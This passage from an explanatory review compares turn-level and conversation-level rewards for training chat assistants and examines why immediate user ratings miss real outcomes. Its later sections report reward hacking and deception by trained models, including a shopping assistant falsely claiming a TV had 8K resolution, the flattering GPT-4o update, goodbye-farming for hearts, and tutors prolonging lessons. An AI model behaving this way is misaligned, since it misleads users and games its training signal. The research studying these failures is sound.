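| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | +3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | −4 | −4 | −4 | −6 |
| 5 | 3 | −4 | −0.5 | +3.5 |

The rewards add up to −0.5, the peak-end score. Turns 2 and 3 felt equally good but earn 3 and 0, so these rewards don't measure how good each turn was.

An assistant trained on such rewards needs the same two numbers to choose well. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that adding the necessary reward history to the state turns such a problem into an ordinary one that standard methods can solve. *To the Max* (2024) makes the point for a judge who counts only the best moment. Suppose a safe reply earns 3, and a risky one earns 5 or 0 with equal probability. If the best moment so far scored 0, the safe reply is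 better (3 against an average of 2.5). If it scored 4, the risky reply is better (an average of 4.5 against 4), because a failure would leave the best score at 4.

Early and colleagues suggested the peak-end rule as an application but did not test it. Their experiments used five simulated control tasks, with labels computed from known formulas. In one task, an agent earns points in a treasure zone only if it has already collected a key, and the reward model is given the agent's position but not whether it has the key. The squared error in predicting total scores was 7.8 for a model that scored each step independently, and between 0.36 and 0.49 for three models with a hidden state. The model that learned only the overall verdict and took differences, as in the table above, often predicted individual rewards poorly, while models that produced a reward at every step did better.

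The best model also tolerated noisy labels. On nearly every measure, the researchers had to shuffle at least 30% of the labels before it did as badly as the independent model did with clean ones. That is encouraging for star ratings, though careless users' errors may be less random than shuffled labels.

Moving from these tasks to chat raises two problems. The network can't distinguish a peak-end judge from an averaging one if the two would give similar verdicts on most of the data. The method also assumes that the judge's hidden state doesn't affect what happens next. This holds for someone reading a transcript, but a user's irritation changes what she types, and therefore the conversation she is judging.

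### Grades for whole episodes

Elahi, Oguchienti and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback*, model the grade directly. A judge gives each complete episode $\tau$ one of $K$ grades, from 0 to $K-1$. The probability of grade $i$ is

$$P(y=i)=\frac{e^{w_i\cdot\phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{j=0}^{K-1}e^{w_j\cdot\phi(\tau)}},$$

where $\phi(\tau)$ is a list of features of the whole episode and the weights $w_i$ are learned from past grades. Training maximizes the expected grade. If the probabilities of grades 0, 1 and 2 are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, for example, the expected grade is 1.5. Five possible grades can carry up to 2.3 bits of information, compared with one bit for a choice between two conversations, although a product whose users nearly always give five stars will get much less.

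The judge's verdict doesn't have to be a sum over the turns. If the features include the worst turn and the last turn, the model can represent a judge who attends mainly to those. But the developer has to choose the features in advance, and the model can't account for anything she leaves out.

Elahi and colleagues prove that the total shortfall from the best possible policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With a hundred times as many episodes, the average shortfall per episode is about a tenth as large. The proof assumes that the learner knows how the environment responds to every action, but nobody knows this about users. In the experiments, an agent collected coins on a small grid and received one of four or six possible grades per episode. It learned good routes over 6,000 episodes, and learned more slowly when some grades were random.

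The practical version of the algorithm returns to the simplest solution and multiplies the adjustment for every action by the same estimated grade, so the kiln reply would again share the credit for the potter's four stars.

### When the ending counts most

None of these studies tested a judge who gives endings extra weight, so the consequences below are inferred. Suppose a user judges a conversation of three replies, each good (1) or bad (0), weighting the first two at 20% each and the last at 60%. Two good replies followed by a bad one score 0.4, which is less than the 0.6 for two bad replies followed by a good one.

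A model that splits this verdict must give 0.6 to a good last reply and 0.2 to a good earlier one. If all three replies were equally useful, the last gets 0.27 too much and each of the others 0.13 too little. Giving each a third instead would predict 0.67 for good, good, bad, well above the real 0.4. In conversations of varying length, the model would have to rely on signs that the end is near, such as thanks or a goodbye, and the replies around them would get the excess credit. The facial guide used by Lee and colleagues would push the model toward more equal credit, since it counts a smile in turn 1 as much as one in turn 3.

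Giving each turn equal credit doesn't remove the judge's bias toward the last reply. Averaged over many conversations, a good first reply raises the verdict by 0.2 and a good last reply raises it by 0.6, so training still reinforces a good last reply three times as strongly. MTPO would learn to prefer conversations with two bad replies followed by a good one because the judge prefers them.

The methods differ more when an early reply makes a later one possible. Suppose the assistant asks a tiresome question in turn 1 that leads to an excellent answer in turn 3. MTPO and equal credit both reward the question, because conversations that contain it end better. Lee and colleagues train on one reply at a time, so the question receives only the share of the verdict assigned to it. If most of the credit goes to the answer in turn 3, the assistant may learn to skip the question that led to it.

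A model with a hidden state could reveal the bias. Early and colleagues ask whether an agent should maximize the biased verdict or try to remove the bias, and they leave the answer to people with more relevant expertise. Removing the bias would be difficult with final verdicts alone, because a strong feeling given ordinary weight can produce the same star rating as a moderate feeling given heavy weight. The developer would need at least some ratings of individual turns to tell them apart.

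It may be easier to change how people judge. In *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions*, participants compared looping videos of an agent's behaviour with no time limit, so they could review every part before choosing. The researchers hoped this would partly offset the peak-end effect. A chat service could similarly show users the transcript before asking for a star rating, as Chu and colleagues did in their study.

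## Which works better in training, turn rewards or conversation rewards?

Lee and colleagues had to infer what each remark contributed to a video call because the participants had rated only the whole call. A simulated user can supply a score after every turn as well as a result at the end, so researchers can train the same model on either and compare. Several teams did this in 2025 and 2026, and most used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or compared their own method with it.

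As with the potter's four stars, GRPO gives every reply in a conversation the same credit, which depends on the scores of a group of conversations with the same opening. If conversation $k$ scores $R_k$, and the group's scores have average $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the credit is

$$A_k=\frac{R_k-\mu}{\sigma}.$$

Suppose an assistant plays a guessing game four times and wins twice, scoring 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so after normalization every reply in the winning games gets +1 and every reply in the losing games gets −1. A clever question gets −1 if a silly final guess loses the game. If the assistant wins all four games or loses all four, every reply gets zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

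### Four ways to credit a question

*UserRL* tested turn rewards within this method on eight simulated tasks, including travel planning, persuasion and a guessing game of this kind. On most tasks, fixed rules award points as the assistant makes progress. The models first imitated conversations by GPT-4o, then practised five of the tasks with Qwen3-32B playing the user.

One example is a winning game with two questions and a correct answer, where only the answer earns a point. The credits below follow from the paper's formulas if the group's average and standard deviation are both 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9.

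| Scheme | First question | Second question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal credit, as in ordinary GRPO | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Turn rewards left unchanged | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Reward-to-go: points from this turn onward, discounted | +0.62 | +0.8 | +1 |
| Turn rewards rescaled to run from 0.5 to 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

Training on unchanged turn rewards soon collapsed. *UserRL* attributes this to the many turns that earn nothing, but the fault may lie in the formula, which subtracts the average score for a whole game from the reward for a single turn. A question then gets −1 whether the assistant goes on to win or lose, so training discourages every question. The collapse is therefore weak evidence against turn rewards in general.

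The other schemes worked. The researchers also compared scoring the whole conversation by a plain sum of the points with scoring it by a discounted sum that gives more weight to early progress.

| Credit for each turn | Conversation score | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | Discounted sum | 0.527 | 0.565 |
| Reward-to-go | Discounted sum | 0.490 | 0.554 |
| Rescaled | Discounted sum | 0.515 | 0.534 |
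| Equal | Plain sum | 0.466 | 0.508 |

Without training, the 4B model averaged 0.293. Switching from the plain sum to the discounted sum raised the average by about 0.06 at both model sizes. Neither method of varying credit between turns beat giving every turn equal credit. These differences may be partly due to chance, since the paper gives no results for repeated runs. They also depend heavily on travel planning, which supplied 471 of the 1,010 test cases.

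It makes sense that the turn schemes added little, because neither distinguishes a good question from a useless one. Rescaling gives both the same credit. Reward-to-go gives more to whichever question was asked closer to the answer, even if an earlier one did more to narrow the possibilities.

In another test, people replaced the simulated user in two of the games. The trained 8B model won 32 of 41 guessing games with people, compared with 23 when GPT-4o played the user, because people volunteered better hints than GPT-4o's "yes", "no" or "maybe". The result is reassuring about the training as a whole, but the test didn't compare the reward schemes.

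### The same signal, whole or in pieces

In two studies of emotional conversations, the turn rewards were more informative because a language model updated a record of the simulated user's state after every reply.

In *MICA*, the record shows how much empathy of three kinds the user still needs. The distance $\phi$ from zero on all three is a measure of unmet need, and each reply earns the amount by which it reduces that distance:

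$$r_t=\phi_{t-1}-\phi_t.$$

If the distance goes from 10 to 7, then 8, then 3, the rewards are 3, −1 and 5, which add up to the total reduction of 7. The GRPO baseline trained on this sum, while MICA used the same rewards turn by turn. This makes the comparison unusually clean, because the two methods differed in how they used the same judgments.

MICA averages two kinds of credit for each reply. One compares the reply's immediate reward with the rewards for all turns in the group. The other sums the discounted rewards from that turn onward and compares the total with those at the same turn in the group's other conversations. The table gives scores on EMPA, a test of long emotional-support conversations, averaged over three training runs.

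| Model | Before training | Sum for the conversation (GRPO) | Immediate turn rewards only | MICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 58.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.3 | 33.7 | 36.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 53.5 | 56.8 | 62.8 | 68.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68.9 | 73.6 | 78.3 | 84.2 |

Immediate turn rewards beat the conversation sum at every size, and MICA did better still. The researchers then varied the balance in the 7B model between credit for a reply's immediate effect and credit for everything that follows. The model passed the most test cases when the weight on what follows, confusingly called the "turn-level" weight, was between 0.5 and 0.7. The differences were small. With an even balance, the model passed 9.0 of 30 cases on average, against 8.0 with immediate effects alone and 8.4 with later effects alone. The clearer benefit was stability, since the number of passes varied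 between trials over three times as much with immediate effects alone as with an even balance.

The researchers also tested rewarding the remaining distance itself instead of the change in it, and compared these rewards across all turns in the group. The 8B model trained this way barely improved on its untrained version. This method can give a poor reply late in a successful conversation a higher reward than an excellent first reply to someone in distress.

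The large EMPA gains should be discounted somewhat because the training environment was adapted from EMPA. The test used a different language model as the judge, but it tracked the same three needs. On EQ-Bench, a separate test of emotional intelligence, the 32B model scored 75.7 with MICA and 74.6 with GRPO. Much of what the models learned may be specific to EMPA's definition of a good conversation.

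*EIBench* keeps the ordinary GRPO credit and uses turn rewards only to redistribute it. Its simulator tracks how upset the user is and how willing she is to trust the assistant, both from 0 to 100. The conversation's score depends on the final state. A reply's own reward $r_t$ is the average of the fall in upset and the rise in trust, divided by 100. The credit for turn $t$ is

$$A_t=A_{\text{conversation}}+\alpha\,(r_t-\bar r),$$

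where $\bar r$ is the conversation's average turn reward and $\alpha$ is 15. Say a conversation has earned a credit of +1 and its three replies have rewards of 0.10, −0.05 and 0.10. The average is 0.05, so the credits become 1.75, −0.5 and 1.75. The second reply upset the user, and training now discourages it even though the conversation went well. The average credit is still 1.

On EIBench's scale, 0 means the user ends in the same state she started in, and 100 means she reaches a realistic good outcome.

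| Training of Qwen3-8B | Score |
|---|---|
| None | −22.4 |
| Conversation score only | −4.9 |
| Turn rewards added without subtracting their average | +10.0 |
| Turn rewards with their average subtracted | +22.4 |

A successful conversation tends to have good turn rewards, so without subtracting the average, all its replies would get a second bonus for the same success, on top of the one in the conversation's credit. The run trained only on the conversation score stopped improving after about 80 steps, so longer training would probably not have closed the gap.

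These gains partly held when the simulator changed. The trained 8B model scored +16.6 when DeepSeek-V4-Pro played the user instead of Qwen3-Max. A 32B model trained the same way scored +28.7 with Qwen3-Max, ahead of all fifteen existing models in the comparison, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 at +23.0. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the 32B model scored +18.9, behind Claude at +24.0, so some of its lead with Qwen3-Max evidently came from learning what that simulator rewards.

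### When turn rewards replace the final result

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, got the opposite result. They trained Qwen3-4B to use software tools, such as a weather search, while Qwen3-8B simulated the user and the tools and judged the conversations. Qwen3-4B scored 35.62 on multi-turn tasks after training with one reward per conversation, and 33.00 after training with one reward per turn. On two sets of single-turn tasks, the scores from the two methods differed by less than a point.

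Their turn scheme differs from those in *MICA* and *EIBench* in two ways that could explain this. It drops the final verdict entirely, and it doesn't compare a reply with others in the group. Instead, a turn reward $r_t$ becomes the credit

$$A_t=\begin{cases}(r_t+1)/2 & \text{if } r_t\ge 0,\\ (r_t-1)/2 & \text{if } r_t<0.\end{cases}$$

A neutral reply, with a reward of 0, gets a credit of +0.5, so training encourages replies that achieved nothing. Tang and colleagues themselves call the design naive. They also lacked the resources for repeated runs, so the gap of 2.6 points may be partly due to chance. The result is a good reason not to assume that more feedback is always better, but it is weak evidence of how a well-built turn reward would perform.

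Dropping the final result isn't always harmful. Training on immediate rewards in the *MICA* table also leaves out a separate reward for the outcome, yet it scores better than training on the conversation sum. The difference is probably in what the turn rewards measure. In *MICA*, they add up to the improvement that the test measures, so a model that earns them is making progress. In the guessing game, questions earn nothing even when they help, and the final point is the only reliable sign that they were good.

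### Adding a different signal

Turn rewards can also cover what the final result leaves out. In *Harmonizing Dense and Sparse Signals in Multi-turn RL*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) trained a sales agent for the Chinese company Meituan on two kinds of reward. At each turn, fixed rules penalized repetition and copying from sales scripts, and favoured replies of about 30 tokens (pieces of words). At the end of the conversation, the agent received a reward for a sale and a penalty for breaking regulations, for example by making false promises.

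The two kinds of reward can differ greatly in size. If the final rewards have a standard deviation of 10 and the turn rewards 0.5, dividing their sum by its standard deviation leaves the turn rewards with about a twentieth of the influence of the final rewards. Yang and colleagues therefore estimate the credit from each kind separately, divide each estimate by its own standard deviation, and add the results.

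| Training | Simulated customers who buy | Repetition between turns |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of real sales conversations | 22.2% | 35.9% |
| GRPO | 22.9% | 15.3% |
| Both kinds of reward, scaled together | 24.1% | 1.7% |
| Both kinds of reward, scaled separately | 24.4% | 2.7% |
| Single exchanges only | 21.6% | 41.8% |

Separate scaling, the paper's main idea, accounts for only 0.3 points of the 1.6-point improvement in sales over GRPO. If large final rewards had drowned out the turn rewards when the two were scaled together, repetition should also have increased, but it fell. The method also differs from GRPO in other ways, including two extra networks that predict future rewards, so the table can't show how much the turn rewards contributed. The last row is more informative, because it shows that an agent that practised only single exchanges sold less than one that merely imitated people,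 and repeated itself constantly.

These sales are simulated. The simulator's conversion rates correlated at .97 with real ones across 50 combinations of product and customer type. This suggests that it can predict which products are hard to sell, but it might still be wrong about which of two agents sells more.

A user's next message can also serve as a signal, and it requires no extra data because the conversation already contains it. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents that talk to a simulated user and operate a company's software. With each message, the simulator also produces a hidden label for what the user is doing. Confirming, finishing or supplying requested information counts as +1, a vague message as 0, and asking for clarification, objecting or changing one's mind as −1. The method compares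 each label with those at the same turn number in the group's other conversations and adds half the result to the ordinary GRPO credit. A check of the company's database determines the final outcome.

The baseline was identical except that it ignored the labels. Over nine sets of tasks and three training runs, using the labels raised the average success rate from 34.7% to 40.6% for Qwen3-8B and from 42.5% to 52.7% for Qwen3-14B. The version with labels did better in every pair of runs. It could also learn from groups in which every conversation had succeeded or every one had failed, where GRPO alone learns nothing. These made up 39% of groups for the smaller model and 31% for the larger one.

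Most of the improvement came from two sets of telecom tasks. For the 14B model, success rose from 26.3% to 83.6% on one and from 50.6% to 82.7% on the other. The other seven sets improved by about 0.4 points on average. In the telecom tasks, the user changes settings on a phone and reports whether that helped, so her next message is direct evidence of whether the last instruction worked. By contrast, a customer changing a flight can't see whether the agent entered the right code.

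Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the content and timing of the labels mattered, using one run of the 8B model per variant.

| Labels used in training | Average success |
|---|---|
| Correct labels | 39.4% |
| None | 34.7% |
| Labels moved by one turn | 33.9% |
| Random labels | 32.7% |
| Labels with plus and minus reversed | 15.1% |

This is good evidence that the reactions carried information about the preceding turn, but they can also mislead. When a user changes her mind, the assistant loses credit for something it may not have caused. The potter accepted the advice about her kiln and moved on, which would count as +1. In the customer-service tasks, a database check at the end of the conversation can correct such mistakes, but the potter did not hear from the tax office for seven months.

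In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) rewarded an assistant for learning about its user. The assistant played the teacher in the simulated teacher-student lessons from *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*. After each turn, a separate model predicted the student's preferred learning style. If the probability it assigned to the correct style rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the assistant received a reward of 0.3 for that turn, plus the usual score at the end of the lesson.

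Gemini 1.5 Pro judged these lessons better tailored to the student in 75% of comparisons with lessons from a teacher trained only on the final score, but rated their overall quality higher in just 40%. A version that rewarded increases in the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons for tailoring and 57.5% for quality. The quality judgments ignored the student's preferred style, so adapting to that style may involve some loss of quality.

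Two other versions of the reward went wrong. When the teacher earned a reward at every turn for how accurate the guess was, instead of how much it had improved, it learned to prolong the lesson to collect more rewards. When it earned a reward for making the guess more certain, whether or not it was correct, it sometimes insisted on hands-on activities after the student had asked for stories, which makes a student who goes along easier to classify.

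Wan and colleagues cite a theorem according to which rewarding improvements makes learning easier without changing the best policy. For conversations that end, this holds only if the total bonus is the same however the conversation goes. Here the total depends on how much the guess about the student has improved by the end, so it still favours lessons that reveal more about the student. The bonus therefore changes the goal as well as speeding up learning, though that change may be desirable.

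### Rewards at three levels in a product

*Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Alibaba on its voice assistant, describes a released system that combines several levels of reward. The assistant practises in simulated businesses, each with its own tools, rules and database. In one task, it has to place a hold on a flight after confirming the details with the customer. GRPO then uses feedback at three levels:

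- **Dialogue:** the final outcome of the conversation.
- **Milestone:** how well the conversation goes when it continues from an intermediate point.
- **Turn:** local checks on what the assistant did in that turn.

To score a complete conversation, a program first checks that the database ended in the required state, then that the assistant made no unauthorized changes. The scoring then covers conduct, such as whether the assistant asked for confirmation before placing the hold. Good conduct doesn't make up for a failed database check, or vice versa. In some tasks the database should stay unchanged because the company's rules forbid what the customer wants.

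Overall success on a set of spoken customer-service tasks rose from 78.4% for the previous release to 82.0%. The gain can't be credited to the three levels of reward, because most of the training changed between the releases. The example still shows that a developer can use both turn and conversation rewards if software can check both.

### What do the results favour?

On balance, the evidence favours adding turn rewards to a conversation score, provided that each turn reward reflects what the reply changed. One reason is that giving every turn equal credit needs a lot of data, and these training runs were short (120 steps for the customer-service agents and 70 for the sales agent), so even a rough signal about individual turns could help. Where no such signal exists, equal credit is a sensible default, as the *UserRL* results suggest. The lookahead rewards for clarifying questions are another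 way to credit a turn, but they require extra simulated conversations.

It's less clear how well this transfers to assistants in use. The open models in these experiments had at most 32 billion parameters, and the strongest models of late 2026 may need less help working out which reply mattered. More importantly, the turn rewards came from rules, from language models acting as judges, or from a simulator's own record of its user. Developers have no running 0-to-100 record of a real user's trust, so they would have to ask her after every reply or estimate it from the text. Wang and colleagues found that language models reading only the conversation predicted users' turn ratings poorly.

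The experiments also relied on untested assumptions about what makes a conversation good. *EIBench* scores the user's state at the end, so two users who start in the same state and end equally calm count the same, even if one became furious in turn 4. *MICA*'s sum also depends only on the user's starting and final states. Both choices are reasonable, but neither study included people's ratings of such conversations afterwards. If the fury would lower those ratings, as the peak-end rule predicts, better credit assignment would only train the assistant more efficiently on a score that doesn't account for the fury.

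## Can every rating given at the time miss what the conversation did for the user?

Yes. The potter gave all her ratings before the tax office wrote to her about the kiln, so no way of combining them could reflect the bill.

Training on such ratings adds a second problem. An assistant can raise its score by making the user expect a good result, whether or not she gets one.

### Rewarding false hopes

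Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this problem and a possible remedy, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. They define the value of advice by what happens once the user acts on it. If the conversation ends at time $k$, the user's utility is

$$U=\sum_{t=k}^{k+N}\gamma^t\, r(s_t,a_t),$$

where $s_t$ is the state of the world, $a_t$ is what the user does, $r$ is how good that is for her, and $N$ is how far ahead the sum looks. The conversation itself counts for nothing. That is reasonable for advice on what to buy, but would be odd for a chat with a companion.

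A user who gives a rating before she knows the result has to guess $U$. The two kinds of feedback differ in where the guess comes from:

$$\text{foresight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim b}[U],\qquad \text{hindsight}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim P}[U].$$

Here $b$ is what the user believes about the world after the conversation, and $P$ is a prediction that doesn't depend on what the assistant told her. The assistant can raise the first quantity just by changing her beliefs, but it has to change what she does to raise the second.

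Suppose a customer wants the cheapest television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant can see the specifications. Liang and colleagues score her choice as 0 if she buys nothing and −1 if she buys a television without 8K resolution. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable television divided by the price she paid.

| Television | Price | 8K resolution | Utility if she buys it |
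|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 0.77 |
| B | $1,010 | No | −1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 |

An honest assistant recommends C, while a dishonest one tells her that B also has 8K resolution, and she leaves believing she has saved $428. If she rates the service before the television arrives, she will probably rate the dishonest assistant higher.

The paper gives an example with the same prices, except that the assistant had no information about B's resolution. A model trained on immediate feedback claimed B had 8K resolution, and the simulated customer bought B. A model trained with hindsight recommended C.

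### What hindsight changed

Liang and colleagues trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise on shopping, restaurants and online courses. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, simulated the customer. It consulted two assistants, made a decision after each conversation, and then picked the service it preferred. With immediate feedback, it compared the services without any information about how its decisions had turned out. With "partial hindsight", it was first told whether the product it had chosen met its requirement.

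These are the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, trained with a standard reinforcement learning method. Both scales run from −1 to 1.

| Feedback used in training | Customer satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

Only an unsuitable purchase scores below zero, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated customers bought something that didn't meet their requirement. Nearly all of them were delighted with the service. During training on immediate feedback, satisfaction rose steadily while utility fell, so a developer who tracked only satisfaction would have thought training was going well.

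The researchers then tested both kinds of training on 200 people, using Llama-3-8B and ten shopping scenarios. Participants picked questions from a short menu, read answers the model had written in advance, and decided whether to buy. After they rated the service, buyers learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone then gave a second rating, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product.

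| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating afterwards (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Most products ask for a rating at the point the first row describes, where the two assistants were practically tied. This first rating had a detectable correlation with true utility for the model trained with hindsight, but not for the one trained on immediate feedback. Although participants didn't spend their own money, and a requirement such as 8K resolution is unusually easy to check, this is direct evidence from people that a satisfaction rating can miss most of the difference between good and bad advice.

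The effects also reached beyond shopping. On a group of tests for made-up facts, Llama-3-8B's average accuracy rose from 44% to 50% after training with hindsight on shopping alone, but fell to 43% after training on immediate feedback instead.

### When the simulated future is wrong

Simulation spares real customers from buying the wrong televisions, but the simulated future has to be accurate. Liang and colleagues argue that errors matter less than one might expect, because the simulator predicts the result without relying on the assistant's claims, so the assistant can't improve the prediction by exaggerating. When they used the same small model as the untrained assistant for the simulator, utility still reached 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the large model. The margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance.

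The argument covers deception but not honest mistakes. If the simulator shares the assistant's false belief about kilns, the simulated tax office accepts the form, the simulated potter is pleased, and training reinforces the bad advice. In the shop experiments, the correct answer was in a table of product features, but no such table exists for a career change or a quarrel with a sister. The experiments therefore provide little evidence on whether hindsight would help where the future is hard to predict.

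The simulation also has to run for long enough. Liang and colleagues prove that stopping after $N$ steps can distort the difference in value between two ways of advising by at most

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max}-r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the largest possible difference in value is 10. If the simulation stops after 10 steps, the error can still be as large as 3.1, and if it stops after 50, the error is at most 0.05. If each step is a week, a ten-week simulation ends long before the letter about the kiln.

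Partial hindsight can also miss omissions, because users eventually discover a false claim but may never learn what the assistant left out. The paper illustrates this with a customer who needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models have them, one at $950 and one at $770. The assistant trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 model, and the customer bought it. By the paper's formula, her utility is 0.81, but she learns only that the dishwasher meets her requirement and has no reason to complain. Similarly, the potter would hear from the tax office about a deduction she shouldn't have taken, but perhaps not about one she had missed.

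### The flattering update to GPT-4o

A related problem arose in ChatGPT, which millions of people use. In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also suspected changes to the model's memory and the use of fresher data. The ratings probably contributed, but the account includes no experiment that separates these causes, so nobody outside the company can say how much.

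Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was "slightly off", but the company released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision. Its tests with users measured thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers and patterns of use, all from around the time of the conversation. They were therefore poorly suited to catching a fault in a reward based on the same kind of signal. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

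### Hearts and goodbyes

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta deliberately trained a model on user reactions and varied how much those reactions counted. They used the heart that people can attach to a reply from Meta's chatbot. Only about 0.1% of replies get one. The team trained a reward model to predict hearts, then combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Real users tried three versions, each on at least a million prompts.

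| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The paper's summary says training maintained helpfulness, which is more favorable than the results in the last row. The 28% increase is also small in absolute terms, from about 100 to 128 hearts per 100,000 replies.

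The model learned to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. This is an example of reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward in a way its developers didn't want. People often used a heart to close a conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions at the end of their replies. A last-turn score would reward a cheerful ending directly, but here ratings of single replies had the same effect because users tended to give them at the end of a conversation.

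The companion apps that used guilt or curiosity to stop people leaving had the opposite fault. Both behaviors get a reaction from the user, and which one a model learns may depend on the reaction the developer counts. Han and colleagues also found that their reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, so a heart reaction would do little to protect the potter from a false reply.

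### Approval, harm and regret

Anthropic has studied ratings of conversations that might harm the user's judgment. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used language models to look for three risks: that users would form false beliefs, adopt value judgments that weren't their own, or act against their values. In some conversations, the assistant confirmed users' theories that others were persecuting them. In others, it wrote complete romantic messages that users appeared to send unchanged. Even the most common severe risk, that of forming false beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand of 1.5 million conversations.

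The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than average. The results changed when the transcript contained signs that harm had already occurred:

- **False beliefs:** Users who appeared to have adopted them still gave more thumbs-up than average.
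- **Judgments and actions:** Users gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Many expressed regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

This fits the case for hindsight, since approval was lower where users had noticed the harm and higher where they probably hadn't. But the comparison is partly circular, because conversations were often classed as harmful on the basis of the user's regret. Users also chose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply to the same message.

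A high thumbs-up rate for disempowering replies doesn't necessarily carry over into training. Sharma and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to invite such replies, then picked the best using one of Anthropic's reward models, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting by its scores barely changed the rate of disempowering replies, so it didn't reproduce users' apparent preference for them but gave little protection against them.

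An experiment can separate the effects of flattery from those of the kind of person who seeks it. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 800 people to discuss a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. In half of the conditions, the assistant affirmed the user's actions about as often as commercial models do, and in the other half it didn't. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the flattering assistant felt about one point more in the right and were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted the assistant more and were more inclined to use it again. In a preprint of the same research, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported that flattery increased rated quality by 9%.

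The assistant that left people less willing to apologize got the better rating. The study recorded what people intended, not whether they later apologized, and some of them may have had nothing to apologize for. The companion experiments with imagined conflicts came slightly closer to measuring behavior, because participants wrote a message to the other person. According to PsyPost, those who had read unflattering replies admitted fault much more often.

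People can still recognize some bad advice at the time. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised models, describes an experiment in which participants seldom adopted moral advice that came with poor reasons. So immediate judgments contain some information about quality, but they are least informative when a bad answer is also pleasant or plausible.

### Can a developer wait for the results?

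Outcomes are a poor substitute for ratings in everyday training. By the time the tax office wrote to the potter, the developer might well have replaced the model that advised her. Results also depend on luck, since someone can get good interview advice and still be rejected. Following people up is expensive and intrusive, and rewarding results alone can favour an assistant that asks twenty tedious questions over one that asks a single question.

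Choosing which outcome to measure is also difficult. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about three-quarters of those who had received personal advice reported following it, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

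That result could mean that the advice did little good, or that general well-being is too broad a measure to detect the effect of one conversation about a sore knee. The reports of following advice are also hard to interpret, because about 60% of the hobby group said they had followed the assistant's advice too. The trial does show that neither a user's compliance nor her approval is a reliable measure of benefit.

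Some conversations, such as brainstorming and companionship, have no agreed outcome. For brainstorming, a developer could ask a week later whether the user had done anything with the ideas. For companionship, researchers have measured well-being. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the wellness app Flourish with US students, designed to test whether it improved their well-being or protected it from decline. Using this measure still requires someone to decide that well-being is the right goal for a companion.

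These difficulties matter less when a developer uses outcomes only to audit a signal that is easier to collect. The developer can keep training on ratings, assign users at random to the old or the new assistant, and follow up a sample of each group. If about half of users succeed at their task, an 80% chance of detecting a five-percentage-point difference in success rates requires roughly 1,600 follow-ups per version. That is a lot of work for one comparison, but far less than finding out the result of every conversation used in training. Luck affects both groups alike, so it increases the number of follow-ups needed without favouring either version.

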